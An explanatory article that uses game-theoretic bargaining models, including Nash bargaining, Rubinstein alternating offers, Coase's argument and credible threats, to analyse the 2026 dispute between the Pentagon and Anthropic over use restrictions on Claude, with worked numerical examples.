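# Game-theoretic models of bargaining between a government and a frontier AI developer

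## The two sides, what they bargain over, and the tools of analysis

Game-theoretic models of bargaining between a government and a frontier AI developer treat the purchase of advanced AI as a negotiation in which both parties can gain from a deal but disagree about its terms. A frontier AI developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in the United States. The parties bargain over price and over use restrictions, which are contract terms or company policies that forbid certain uses of an AI system. Use restrictions have caused most of the trouble so far. Governments may prefer an "any lawful use" term, which lets them use the system for anything the law permits.

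Either side can also walk away, threaten the other or take the dispute to the public. All of this happened in early 2026, when the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) shut out Anthropic after the company refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, suits this case because a threat has little effect unless the other side believes it.

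### What each side wants

The government wants the most capable AI systems available, and plenty of them. Washington has left building AI to private firms. The catch, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Sovereignty Paradox at Home and Abroad*, is that the state would expect to become the heaviest user of their products, for national security and on its own terms.

"On its own terms" is a demand for control. In January 2026, a Pentagon strategy memo ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, and to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". In *Military AI Policy by Contract* (2026), the procurement-law scholar Jessica Tillipman reads this wording as covering refusals and filters inside the model as well as contract clauses. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*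 (2026), the Pentagon's position is that mass surveillance of Americans is already illegal. It most likely still opposes a company's limit on such surveillance because the company would also get to judge borderline cases, which the Pentagon wants to judge itself.

The two sides also bargain over continuity of supply, because a commander who plans around an AI system needs it to stay available and behave consistently. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) uses the term "supplier boundary control" for the danger that a vendor changes what the armed forces can do by changing its policies, pushing an update or withdrawing the service. Rights to roll back an update help a little, but a buyer whose system runs on someone else's model still depends on that supplier.

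Government revenue matters more to the developer than the size of any one contract suggests. Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon had a ceiling of $200 million, but insiders told Axios that lasting exclusion would cost the company tens of billions in direct and indirect contracts over the coming years. *Becoming a State Project* (Theine and Bettin, 2026) contrasts older platform companies, which tried to bypass the state, with frontier AI firms, which seek its procurement and patronage. Bowne (2023) surveyed and interviewed decision-makers at AI firms for *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts* and found that they see the Pentagon as an attractive customer despite its contract law.

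Reputation can have the opposite effect. After OpenAI reached its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion, hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter backing Anthropic's position, and a user boycott helped move Anthropic's Claude to the top of the App Store.

Developers also want limits on use for their own sake, or say they do. Wanting limits proves little about motive, because, as Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits of AI governance* (2026) points out, technology contracts very often rule out certain countries, industries or users who are children. Motive still matters to the analysis, because a developer that fears bad publicity will drop a limit for enough money, while one that thinks the use is wrong may refuse any amount or demand more than any government would pay.

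The sides also bargain over enforcement. In Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?*, Tillipman distinguishes what a restriction covers from whether it can be enforced. A clause that repeats existing law forbids nothing new, but it may give the company a claim for breach of contract, which would be decided months or years after the event. Filters that the developer runs on its own cloud servers can stop a use as someone attempts it, and it may be unclear whether the government has any right to make the developer switch them off.

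### How the US government buys AI

Federal agencies buy AI by several routes, and the route determines whose terms the parties start from. Most purchases treat AI as commercial software under Part 12 of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal contracts. Under Part 12, the government gets roughly the same terms as other customers. The vendor's acceptable use policy is therefore the default, and an agency that wants wider rights needs the vendor's consent and often has to pay extra.

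Many agencies never negotiate over AI separately. They switch on features such as Microsoft Copilot or Google Gemini within a software licence they already hold, and would have to reopen the whole agreement to change the AI terms. Others order from the Multiple Award Schedule, a set of master contracts negotiated in advance by the General Services Administration (GSA), a central purchasing agency. GSA bargains over the terms of use in these contracts, and the agency that places the order inherits those terms.

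Part 15 of the FAR gives an agency the most room to negotiate tailored terms, including usage rights, but it is slow, and agencies in a hurry avoid it. "Other transaction" agreements, which are used for research, prototypes and some production, are not covered by the FAR, so their terms are whatever the parties agree to. The Pentagon used these agreements in 2025 for awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. According to a comment from the University of Oxford, the administration accepted Anthropic's restrictions at the time.

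A developer can thus ask for use limits on every route, but the routes differ in who has to give something up to move away from the starting point. In 2026 GSA tried to move the starting point itself. Its March draft of a standard AI clause would have given the government a licence to use a contractor's system "for any lawful Government purpose". After industry objected, a June revision confined the licence to the purposes of the particular contract, as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains. Under the final clause, effective since 19 October, the vendor generally keeps the model and the government gets a licence to use it. Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) adds that contractors must help the government move its data to a competing service, which addresses the continuity problem. The clause also overrides any vendor policy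 or terms of service that conflict with it, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, and Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) expects vendors who had counted on Part 12's commercial terms to keep complaining. A developer that cares about a limit would probably be better off putting it in the contract than relying on the policy on its website.

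The government has unusual powers as a buyer, even when the limits in a contract are well drafted. Under a FAR contract, it can end the deal for its own convenience or order changes to the work, while a contractor who objects must typically keep performing and claim money afterwards. Other transaction agreements lack this standard disputes procedure, so each side has only the protections it negotiated.

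### A game in two moves

In game theory, a game consists of players, the strategies open to each, and payoffs, which are numbers representing how much each player values each outcome. A strategy specifies what a player would do at every point where it might have to choose, including points that play never reaches. The following example shows why those unreached points matter. Its figures are imaginary and are in millions of dollars a year.

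Suppose a developer's system is worth 100 to a government that may use it for anything lawful, and 90 if the developer keeps two limits on its use. The price is fixed at 60. Serving the government costs the developer 20. Dropping the limits would reduce the developer's payoff by another 30, which covers lost customers, departing staff and the value its owners place on principle. Buying a rival's system instead would leave the government 20 better off, net of the price. The government demands any lawful use and says it will buy from the rival if the developer refuses. The developer moves first and accepts or refuses. If it refuses, the government either buys the system with the limits in place or buys from the rival.

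| Outcome | Government's payoff | Developer's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Developer accepts any lawful use | 100 − 60 = 40 | 60 − 20 − 30 = 10 |
| Developer refuses, government buys with the limits | 90 − 60 = 30 | 60 − 20 = 40 |
| Developer refuses, government leaves | 20 | 0 |

The bottom row shows the disagreement payoffs, which are what each party gets if they make no deal. The government gets 20 from its outside option, the best deal it could make elsewhere. The developer gets nothing because it has no other buyer for this work. Its payoff could fall below zero if it were designated a supply-chain risk, a formal US finding that bars a supplier's products from some or all defence or federal work, since that might cost it other customers as well.

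A Nash equilibrium, after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. In symbols:

$$u_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}^*) \ \ge\ u_i(s_i, s_{-i}^*) \quad \text{for every player } i \text{ and every alternative } s_i$$

Here $u$ is a player's payoff, $s_i^*$ is that player's equilibrium strategy, and $s_{-i}^*$ are the other players' equilibrium strategies.

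The example has two such equilibria. In one, the developer refuses and the government plans to buy anyway. In the other, the government plans to leave after a refusal, so the developer accepts because it prefers 10 to 0. This second equilibrium passes the test only because the government collects its 40 without having to carry out its threat.

The government would not carry out its threat to leave, because leaving is worth 20 to it and buying with the limits is worth 30. A threat is credible only if its maker would find it worthwhile to carry out when the time came, so this one is not credible. The economist Reinhard Selten addressed this problem in 1965 by requiring the strategies to form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, meaning every part of the game that starts at some decision and runs to the end. Strategies that meet this requirement form a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Every choice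 in it is the best one available when the player makes it, so nobody believes an empty threat. In a game this simple, one can find the equilibrium by backward induction, which means solving the last move first. The developer can see that the government would buy, so it refuses. *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams to Hybrid Threat Modeling* (2026), a paper on deterring hostile operations between states, uses the same refinement to rule out attackers who threaten operations that would not benefit them.

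The outcome changes if the rival's system would leave the government with 35. The government would then do better by leaving than by buying with the limits, so its threat is credible, and the developer accepts because 10 is still better than 0. If dropping the limits would also reduce the developer's payoff by 50 instead of 30, accepting would leave it with -10, so it refuses and the government leaves. The parties then get 35 between them, when a deal with the limits in place would have been worth 70. They lose this value partly because the price is fixed, which prevents the developer from offering a discount to keep the limits.

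### What "Chicago School" means

The Chicago School is a tradition in economics and law, centred on the University of Chicago, that uses price theory and self-interest to explain contracts, regulation and politics. Price theory studies how costs and prices affect the choices of people pursuing their own ends, most often in markets where no single buyer or seller has much influence. The school produced a body of ideas about deals and the state, and other economists have since restated much of it as games, but "Chicago School game theory" is not a single established doctrine.

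Ronald Coase and Lester Telser are the central figures in the analysis of deals. Coase argued in 1960 that parties who can bargain without cost will reach an efficient arrangement whoever initially holds the legal right. In 1980 Telser analysed self-enforcing agreements, which the parties keep without a court because the future relationship is worth more to them than the gain from breaking the agreement.

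Economists writing about the state have been less trusting. George Stigler in 1971 treated regulation as something industries demand and politicians supply, and Sam Peltzman in 1976 had the regulator weigh the support of producers against that of consumers. Gary Becker modelled punishment as a price on conduct, and later modelled politics as competition among pressure groups. In the same line of thought, Fred McChesney's 1987 theory of rent extraction holds that a politician can profit by threatening a firm with costly action and then taking payment to hold off.

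Most of the early Chicago economists preferred price theory to game theory. Stigler's 1964 article on oligopoly examines how firms watch one another for secret price cuts, a highly strategic subject, without using formal game theory. Telser was an exception and published *Competition, Collusion, and Game Theory* in 1972.

Chicago School writers on antitrust had argued that predatory pricing, selling below cost to drive out a rival, is seldom profitable, so nobody should take the threat very seriously. In 1982 two papers, one by David Kreps and Robert Wilson and one by Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, showed that this argument can fail when rivals are even slightly uncertain about the established firm. If they suspect it might be the sort that always fights, the firm can gain by fighting early, because each fight deters later entrants. The government in the two-move game could reason the same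 way. Because it deals with several developers over many years, it might carry out a threat and accept 20 today instead of 30 so that the next developer believes its threats.

Roger Myerson, a founder of modern bargaining theory, is hard to place in any one camp. He joined Chicago in 2001, but he did his best-known work earlier at Northwestern University, on auctions and on bargaining between parties with private information. That work does not belong to the Chicago School chronologically, and its method probably differs too.

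### The formal literature on this question

As of December 2026, there appears to be no published formal model of a government bargaining with an AI developer over price and permitted uses. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes an emerging body of models of AI development and regulation. In these models, the government typically regulates AI but does not buy it. *Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance* (2026) simulates AI firms, users and regulators who gradually shift to whichever strategy has earned higher payoffs. When rewards and penalties are weak, cooperation collapses from all 64 starting points. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (2025) uses a similar method to study reputation, and finds that press coverage can push developers towards safe products unless the reporting is unreliable or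 safety is too expensive. This finding is relevant to a developer's concern for its reputation, but no customer in the model can blacklist the developer.

*Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) is the closest paper in method. It models a general-purpose developer and a specialist firm bargaining over how to share revenue. One of the rules it applies is the Nash bargaining solution, which selects the agreement that maximizes the product of the two parties' gains. However, both bargainers are companies, and the developer's main choice is how open to make its model.

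Models of coercion usually have states on both sides. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) models the dispute between the United States and Denmark over Greenland as a game in which each chooses once, without seeing the other's choice. In the only equilibrium without randomised choices, the United States applies pressure and Denmark accepts. The paper concludes that resistance requires outside support, such as a coalition. For a developer under threat, that support could come from competitors or the courts. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) adapts signalling games from the study of war to a state that wants to convince another state it would not abuse an overwhelming advantage in AI. A government that asks a supplier to trust it with unrestricted use has a similar problem on a smaller scale.

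Research on how governments and AI companies deal with each other is mostly qualitative. Singh and Reuel, in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, sort the relationship into four modes in which power grows or erodes, and Bowne uses social exchange theory, a sociological account of why parties enter relationships and stay in them. Neither framework yields an equilibrium that one could check against events. The analysis below therefore applies general models of bargaining, threats and reputation. Economists and political scientists built those models for other disputes, and some fit this one badly.

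## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, move by move

Anthropic and the Pentagon worked together for well over a year under use restrictions that both had accepted. The fullest record of how that arrangement ended is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California on 27 August 2026. Judge Rita Lin ruled mostly for Anthropic, but she also set out the facts that neither side contests.

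### Limits that both sides accepted

US intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. According to Understanding AI, Claude was approved for classified work late that year through a partnership with Amazon and the data-analysis company Palantir. From March 2025 the Pentagon also used Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. By January 2026 the usage policy for this work allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but it had always banned lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

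Anthropic could not see what the military did with Claude and had no technical way to block a forbidden use, so it relied on the Pentagon to honor the written bans.

The government showed no sign of worry about this arrangement. Its security officials gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, with the bans in force. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed its agreement with Anthropic and gave three rivals the same $200 million ceiling. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash* reports that in August Anthropic also agreed to supply the civilian government for $1 per agency for a year. The company presumably set that price to gain a foothold in those agencies.

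### The demand for all lawful uses

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing GenAI.mil, the platform that gives Pentagon staff access to commercial AI models. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". It first made this demand in September, according to Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), a filing in one of the company's two lawsuits. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept its bans on autonomous warfare and domestic mass surveillance. From 4 December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, traded emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering.

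Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then extended the demand on Anthropic to all suppliers. A strategy memo issued by the Department of War (2026) on 9 January set a 180-day deadline for "any lawful use" language. An exception for Anthropic would now have breached department-wide policy, which made it harder for Michael to grant one. Hegseth also told officials to insist on systems whose components they could swap quickly. That would make it easier to leave a supplier, but the work had barely begun.

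The memo came six days after US forces captured Nicolás Maduro in Caracas, reportedly using Claude in the raid. *When Anthropic and the Pentagon Went to War* (Rinehart, 2026) starts its account with the raid. The raid may have hardened attitudes, but it can't explain the demand, which was already months old.

### What each side argued

The Pentagon argues that, within the law, the president and the officials who answer to the president should decide what the armed forces do. It objects that a supplier that adds its own list of forbidden uses takes part of that decision away from them, though nobody elected it. In a post quoted in MeriTalk's *Trump Bans Federal Agencies From Using Anthropic’s AI*, Michael said the military should not have to call Amodei for permission to shoot down a drone swarm. Rinehart finds the Pentagon's principle reasonable but thinks it made a mistake by retaliating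 against Anthropic for turning down the new terms.

In March Michael added a security argument, writing that a hostile supplier could disable the model or change its behaviour during a war. The argument was weak because Anthropic cannot access a model once the military has installed it. The government's lawyers later backed away from the claim and argued instead that Anthropic might secretly alter a model before delivering it.

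Anthropic gave a different reason for each of its two limits. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) objects to fully autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets with no human involved, mainly because today's AI is too unreliable for them. Its objection to mass domestic surveillance is about rights. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. Amodei concluded that where such surveillance is legal, the law has not caught up with AI.

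Better models could have made the weapons limit unnecessary. Anthropic offered joint research toward that goal, but the Pentagon did not take up the offer. The objection to surveillance would have remained however much the models improved.

Anthropic accepted that the Pentagon was free not to buy from it. Amodei called the choice of contractor the Pentagon's prerogative and repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. The company's lawyer told the appeals court in May that a government can choose not to buy the model if it dislikes it, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

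The two sides still disagree about whether Anthropic asked for a say in operations. Michael has sworn that at a meeting on 4 December Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to a limit. Anthropic denies ever seeking an approval role. Both may be describing the same offer to consider exceptions on request, which is more generous than a flat ban but would require the Pentagon to contact the company during an emergency. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use, and the district court found no sign that the company had tried to stop it.

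### The ultimatum and the refusal

At a meeting with Amodei on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns understandable, and said that other vendors had never raised them. The meeting ended with a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February for Anthropic to accept all lawful uses. If it did not, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department's partners and other agencies. Alternatively, the Pentagon might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions.

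The Defense Production Act is a Korean War-era law that lets the government direct private production for national defence. Before the deadline, Understanding AI described two ways the government could use it. The government could rewrite the contract, which would have changed little at first, since the Pentagon said it had no immediate plans for either forbidden use. Or it could order Anthropic to train a version of Claude without safeguards. That would have been harder to make work, because the government can't easily force a company to build a good model. Anthropic could have kept its best researchers on other projects, and the retraining might have made the model misbehave in unexpected ways.

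Amodei called the two threats contradictory, since one treats Anthropic as a security risk and the other treats Claude as essential to security. The government could still make both threats, because each only had to be harmful to Anthropic. But carrying out one would have let the government use Claude on its own terms, while carrying out the other would have left it without Claude. By raising the Defense Production Act, Hegseth also revealed how much the Pentagon wanted Claude, which made the threat to do without it less believable.

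Anthropic had other reasons to doubt that threat. Claude was the only model running in the military's classified systems. The Pentagon had just cleared Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, for classified work, but ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon to Phase Out Anthropic’s Claude After Trump Blacklists AI Firm* reports doubts that Grok was an equivalent replacement. Anthropic could not know how much disruption Hegseth would accept to avoid giving way.

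The Pentagon sent what it called its best and final offer, and Amodei refused it on 26 February. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic said that the new language made "virtually no progress" on the two limits, but that the company was not walking away from the talks. That day a Pentagon spokesman repeated the threats to end the partnership and designate the company, but did not mention the Defense Production Act.

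### From announcement to formal designation

At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline had passed, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others that depended on it. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain-risk designation and barred military contractors from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". Both men required the company to keep serving the Pentagon during the phase-out, and Trump threatened civil and criminal consequences if it did not cooperate. The next day the United States and Israel attacked Iran, in an operation that, according to Rinehart, depended heavily on Anthropic's technology. Hegseth presumably knew of the planned attack when he set the six-month period.

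Afterwards, Michael wrote a four-page justification dated 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal designations on 3 March. Yet on the morning of 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing, "I think we are very close here." Anthropic received the notices of designation later that day. A memo then gave the armed forces 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

Hegseth issued designations under two statutes. Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code lets the secretary exclude a supplier from the Pentagon's national security systems. Section 4713 of Title 41, part of a 2018 law that Congress passed with Russian and Chinese technology firms in mind, can lead to a supplier's exclusion from the whole federal government. Both statutes address the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system. Courts later struck down the first designation and upheld the second.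 The outcome was still under challenge in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

Hegseth's announcement was broader than either statute. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, government lawyers conceded in court that contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. For the first few days, however, contractors had to decide what to do based on the broader announcement.

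### Replacing Claude during a war

The Pentagon needed more than six months to move its classified work off Anthropic. By May it had agreements with xAI, Google and six other companies for classified systems, which gave it much better alternatives than it had in February. On 10 September Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved and that Maven, the Palantir platform that sorts military intelligence, had switched "months ago". He also said that relying on a single model had been a mistake, regardless of the dispute (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

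The Pentagon announced in October that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, as MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* reports. Unnamed sources told the BBC that staff had still used Claude the week before, for intelligence work and to support operations against Iran. TVN24's *Problemy Pentagonu z AI. "Nie można po prostu podłączyć i uruchomić"*, which relays the BBC's findings, also quotes a former defence official who thinks Claude's deep integration with Maven made it hard to remove. This is hard to reconcile with Michael's account of an early switch, and the public evidence doesn't settle who is right.

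### What the dispute was worth in dollars

Even at its ceiling of $200 million over two years, an average of $100 million a year, the contract was worth less than 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue. Harris and Cho's *US Federal Government And Anthropic* reports that the company's run-rate revenue, a yearly figure projected from current sales, was $14 billion on 12 February.

The designation put much more revenue at risk, because it could frighten off other customers. Anthropic told the district court that the full set of measures could cut its revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50 to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with concerns. One partner, with a contract worth millions a year, switched to a rival model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

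These estimates deserve some scepticism because they come from a litigant that had to show serious harm. By May Anthropic's run-rate revenue had passed $47 billion, more than three times the February figure, and Harris and Cho suggest that the financial effect may prove modest. But a court order had blocked most of the measures since late March, so this growth doesn't show what the measures would have done in full force. The burden on the government is harder to estimate. It consists of months of rebuilding military systems during a war, and nobody has published a figure for it.

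### The game tree

Reduced to its main choices, the dispute runs as follows.

1. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon can keep the existing limits or demand all lawful uses. It makes the demand.
2. Anthropic can accept, refuse outright or offer a compromise. It offers to drop everything except the two limits.
3. In February 2026 the Pentagon can take the offer, keep talking until its own deadline in July, buy elsewhere or issue a threat. It threatens, and allows three days.
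4. Anthropic can accept or refuse, without knowing whether the government will act. It refuses.
5. The government can buy with the limits, cancel and buy elsewhere, compel supply or designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. It picks the designation and keeps using Claude in the meantime.
6. Anthropic can give in, settle or sue. It negotiates until 4 March and sues on 9 March.

In the two-move example, the government's threat to leave was credible only if the rival's system was a good enough substitute. Because Claude was the only model in the classified systems, the Pentagon probably lacked such a substitute in February.

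In the tree, Anthropic avoids punishment by giving in at the fourth step, as Hegseth's ultimatum implied it would. The government later undercut this assumption by arguing that Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract said. If that was the danger, signing would not have removed it, and the district court read the argument as conceding this. If Anthropic would have been punished either way, the threat gave it no reason to comply.

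The fifth move, the designation, is the odd one. The Pentagon could have freed itself from both limits by cancelling the contract, using ordinary procurement powers that Anthropic did not contest. The designation does remove Claude from contractors' products more thoroughly, which mattered because the military got much of its access through partners such as Palantir. But it also led to two lawsuits and did not make the replacements ready any sooner.

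## The view that bargaining finds the efficient terms

The end of the Anthropic dispute is a puzzle to an economist in the Chicago tradition, because both sides lost heavily in a fight that a change in price might have prevented. If a government and a developer can negotiate easily and pay each other, both can gain by replacing any contract term that wastes value and adjusting the price. A use restriction should then survive exactly when it is worth more to the developer than its removal is worth to the government. Threats should affect the price but not whether the restriction survives.

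### Why the starting terms should not matter

*The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase 1960) makes the argument with a cattle-raiser whose animals trample a neighbour's crops. Adding a third steer destroys crops worth $3. If the law makes the cattle-raiser liable, he must pay $3 in compensation to keep that steer. If he is not liable, the farmer will pay him up to $3 to keep the herd at two, and he gives up that payment by keeping the third steer. The steer costs him $3 either way, so the herd ends up the same size, and the law affects only who pays whom.

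A use restriction can work the same way. The following figures are invented, in millions of dollars a year, and replace those of the two-move game because the price is now negotiable. As before, removing the restriction helps the government and hurts the developer.

| Terms | Value to the government | Cost to the developer | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the restriction | 100 | 40 | 60 |
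| Without the restriction | 130 | 90 | 40 |

The joint surplus is the contract's value to the government minus its cost to the developer, and the price divides that surplus between them. Suppose the starting point is the developer's own policy. The government would pay at most 30 to remove the restriction and the developer would want at least 50, so the restriction stays. Now suppose the starting point is the government's standard clause, with an unrestricted contract at a price of 110 that leaves each side with 20. The developer would give a discount of up to 50 to add the restriction, and the government would accept any discount above 30. A discount of 40 lowers the price to 70 and leaves each side with 30.

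The same trade improves any unrestricted deal, whatever its price. If the parties restore the restriction and cut the price by 40, the government loses 30 in value but saves 40, and the developer loses 40 in revenue but avoids a cost of 50, so each is 10 better off. The comparison does not depend on what happens if the talks fail, so a threat should not be able to reverse it.

Coase did not state a formal theorem. In the modern version given in Medema (2020), rational parties with no transaction costs reach an efficient result no matter who holds the rights at first. That result is the same for every initial allocation of rights only if further conditions hold. Roughly, transferring money between the parties must not change what they jointly want, and neither party's valuation may be limited by what it can afford.

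Part of the record fits Coase's argument. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions in the autumn of 2025 and kept two, as one would expect if dropping the others did it little harm. But in its account of the talks, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes arguments about safety and drafts of contract language. It does not mention a premium for dropping the last two limits or a discount for keeping them.

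### How the parties settle on a price

Coase left the exact payment to the "shrewdness" of the bargainers. According to Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, economists long agreed that only some vague notion of bargaining ability could settle it. In 1950, John Nash instead set out conditions that a reasonable division should meet: it wastes nothing, it treats identical players identically, it does not depend on the units used to measure payoffs, and it does not change when options nobody would have chosen are removed. Only the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over their disagreement payoffs, meets them all.

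Write $d_G$ and $d_D$ for the disagreement payoffs of the government and the developer, and $p$ for the price of the restricted system. Then:

$$\max_{p}\ (100 - p - d_G)(p - 40 - d_D) \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 70 + \tfrac{1}{2}(d_D - d_G)$$

If both would get nothing without a deal, the price is 70 and each gains 30. Rasmusen, an economist at Indiana University, explains the equal split intuitively by saying that whoever has the bigger share loses more if talks break down and so has less reason to be tough.

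Nash's rule leaves out the haggling itself. Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, put it back by letting two players take turns proposing how to divide a pie. Waiting is costly, so a share received one round later is worth only a fraction $\delta$ of the same share today. Let $x$ be the share that a proposer keeps. A player who refuses an offer becomes the next proposer and will keep $x$ then, which is worth $\delta x$ now. The current proposer therefore has to offer $\delta x$ and has no reason to offer more:

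$$1 - x = \delta x \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = \frac{1}{1+\delta}$$

With $\delta = 0.9$ and the government proposing first, the government takes 31.6 of the 60 and pays 68.4. With $\delta = 0.99$ it pays 69.85. As the time between offers shrinks, the advantage of going first disappears and the price approaches 70. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, proved the general connection between bargaining of this kind and Nash's rule. The connection holds whether the parties settle because they dislike waiting or because they fear that the talks will collapse.

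Patience affects the price a lot. If the government discounts the future at twice the developer's rate, its share falls to a third and the price rises to 80. Rubinstein also studied players who pay a fixed cost for every round. In that version, a first proposer with the lower cost takes the entire surplus, so a government that proposes first and has a slightly lower cost could push the price down to 40. The restriction stays in the contract in all of these cases because removing it would leave less to divide.

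In Rubinstein's model with discounting, the players also agree in the first round. This is where the model fits the dispute worst, because the Pentagon and Anthropic talked from September to March and never agreed. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein note that delay can occur even between fully informed players, for example when both pay the same fixed cost per round, and they doubt that full information guarantees an efficient outcome. In *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model*, Busch and Wen (1995) let each player take actions that affect the other while they disagree, and found that the model can then have several equilibria. Their version is closer to this dispute, in which each side criticized the other in the press while they negotiated.

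### What a threat buys

Suppose the government threatens a measure that would cost the developer 50 and the government 10 if they fail to agree. The disagreement payoffs become −50 for the developer and −10 for the government, and the formula gives a price of 50. The government now gains 50 from the deal and the developer gains 10. An unrestricted deal under the same threat would give the government 40 and the developer 0, so both still prefer to keep the restriction. The threat only moves 20 from the developer to the government.

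The government's threat works because carrying it out would hurt the developer more than the government. The price falls by half the difference between the two harms, so a threat that harmed each side by 50 would not change it. If the developer could credibly raise the government's loss from 10 to 30, perhaps through litigation or by suddenly ending technical support, the price would rise from 50 to 60.

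When Nash added threats to his theory in 1953, he assumed that each side commits in advance to carrying out its threat. That is a strong assumption for a government whose payoff would be −10 if it did so.

Coase considered people who make trouble in order to be paid to stop. A cattle-raiser, for example, might enlarge the herd before negotiating to get more money from the farmer. Coase thought this could work, but he called such manoeuvres "preliminaries" that do not affect the final outcome.

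Hegseth's ultimatum fits poorly with this view. The Pentagon asked to use the model for all lawful purposes, but if threats are a way to get a better price, it should have asked for a discount.

### A better offer elsewhere

A rival's system also affects the price, but economists have often miscalculated by how much. Suppose the government could buy from a rival and be 45 better off after paying. Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, treat such an alternative as an outside option, which gives a price of 55. They call it naive to enter the 45 as the government's disagreement payoff, which would give a price of 47.5.

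| What the alternative is worth to the government | Price if it is a disagreement payoff | Price if it is an outside option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 70 |
| 25 | 57.5 | 70 |
| 45 | 47.5 | 55 |
| 60 | 40 | 40 |

The difference comes from what the government receives during the talks. If it has to end them to get the rival's system, it gets no benefit from that system while they continue, so threatening to leave matters only if leaving is worth more than staying. Staying is worth 30, so an alternative worth 25 doesn't affect the deal. If the alternative is worth 45, the developer has to cut its price until the government gets 45 from the deal. It has no reason to cut further, because the government couldn't get more by leaving. Under the disagreement-payoff approach, the government gets 45 plus half of the remaining 15.

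In the experiment by Binmore and colleagues, the outside-option prediction did well against the conventional one. The lower price can still be right if the government could run the rival's system throughout the talks, because it would then get that system's benefits without leaving and so have a real disagreement payoff. The same applies if an outside event might break off the talks and force the government to use the rival. Hegseth's order to favour components that officials can swap quickly might eventually put the Pentagon in that stronger position.

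In the actual talks, the military kept using Claude under the old limits, so delay did little harm to either side until late February. The deadline changed that. Ultimatums are hard to model because the result depends on when a player can leave. In the calculation above, the government can leave only after hearing an offer from the developer, so the developer always gets a last chance to save the deal. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein describe a variant by Avner Shaked in which a player can leave as soon as the other side refuses its offer, as in a market where people close deals by telephone. The Pentagon presumably meant its "best and final offer" on 26 February to be believed, but Shaked's variant has some equilibria in which such a claim is believable and others in which it is not.

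### When the price cannot move

So far, changes in bargaining power have affected only the price. The outcome is different if the price is fixed at 70 and the government repeats its threat. If the developer drops the restriction, it receives 70 and bears costs of 90, for a payoff of −20. Refusing would leave it with −50, so it accepts. The government's payoff rises from 30 to 60 and the developer's falls from 30 to −20, so the joint surplus drops from 60 to 40. With a flexible price, the developer would have offered a discount and kept the restriction.

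The result does not depend on the developer's loss from dropping the restriction being exactly 50. At a fixed price, the developer gives in whenever that loss is below 80. Removing the restriction is worth only 30 to the government, so when the loss is between 30 and 80, the threat produces a change that lowers the parties' combined payoff. Above 80, the developer refuses. If the government then carries out the threat, the parties get −10 and −50, instead of the combined 60 they would have received from a deal that kept the restriction.

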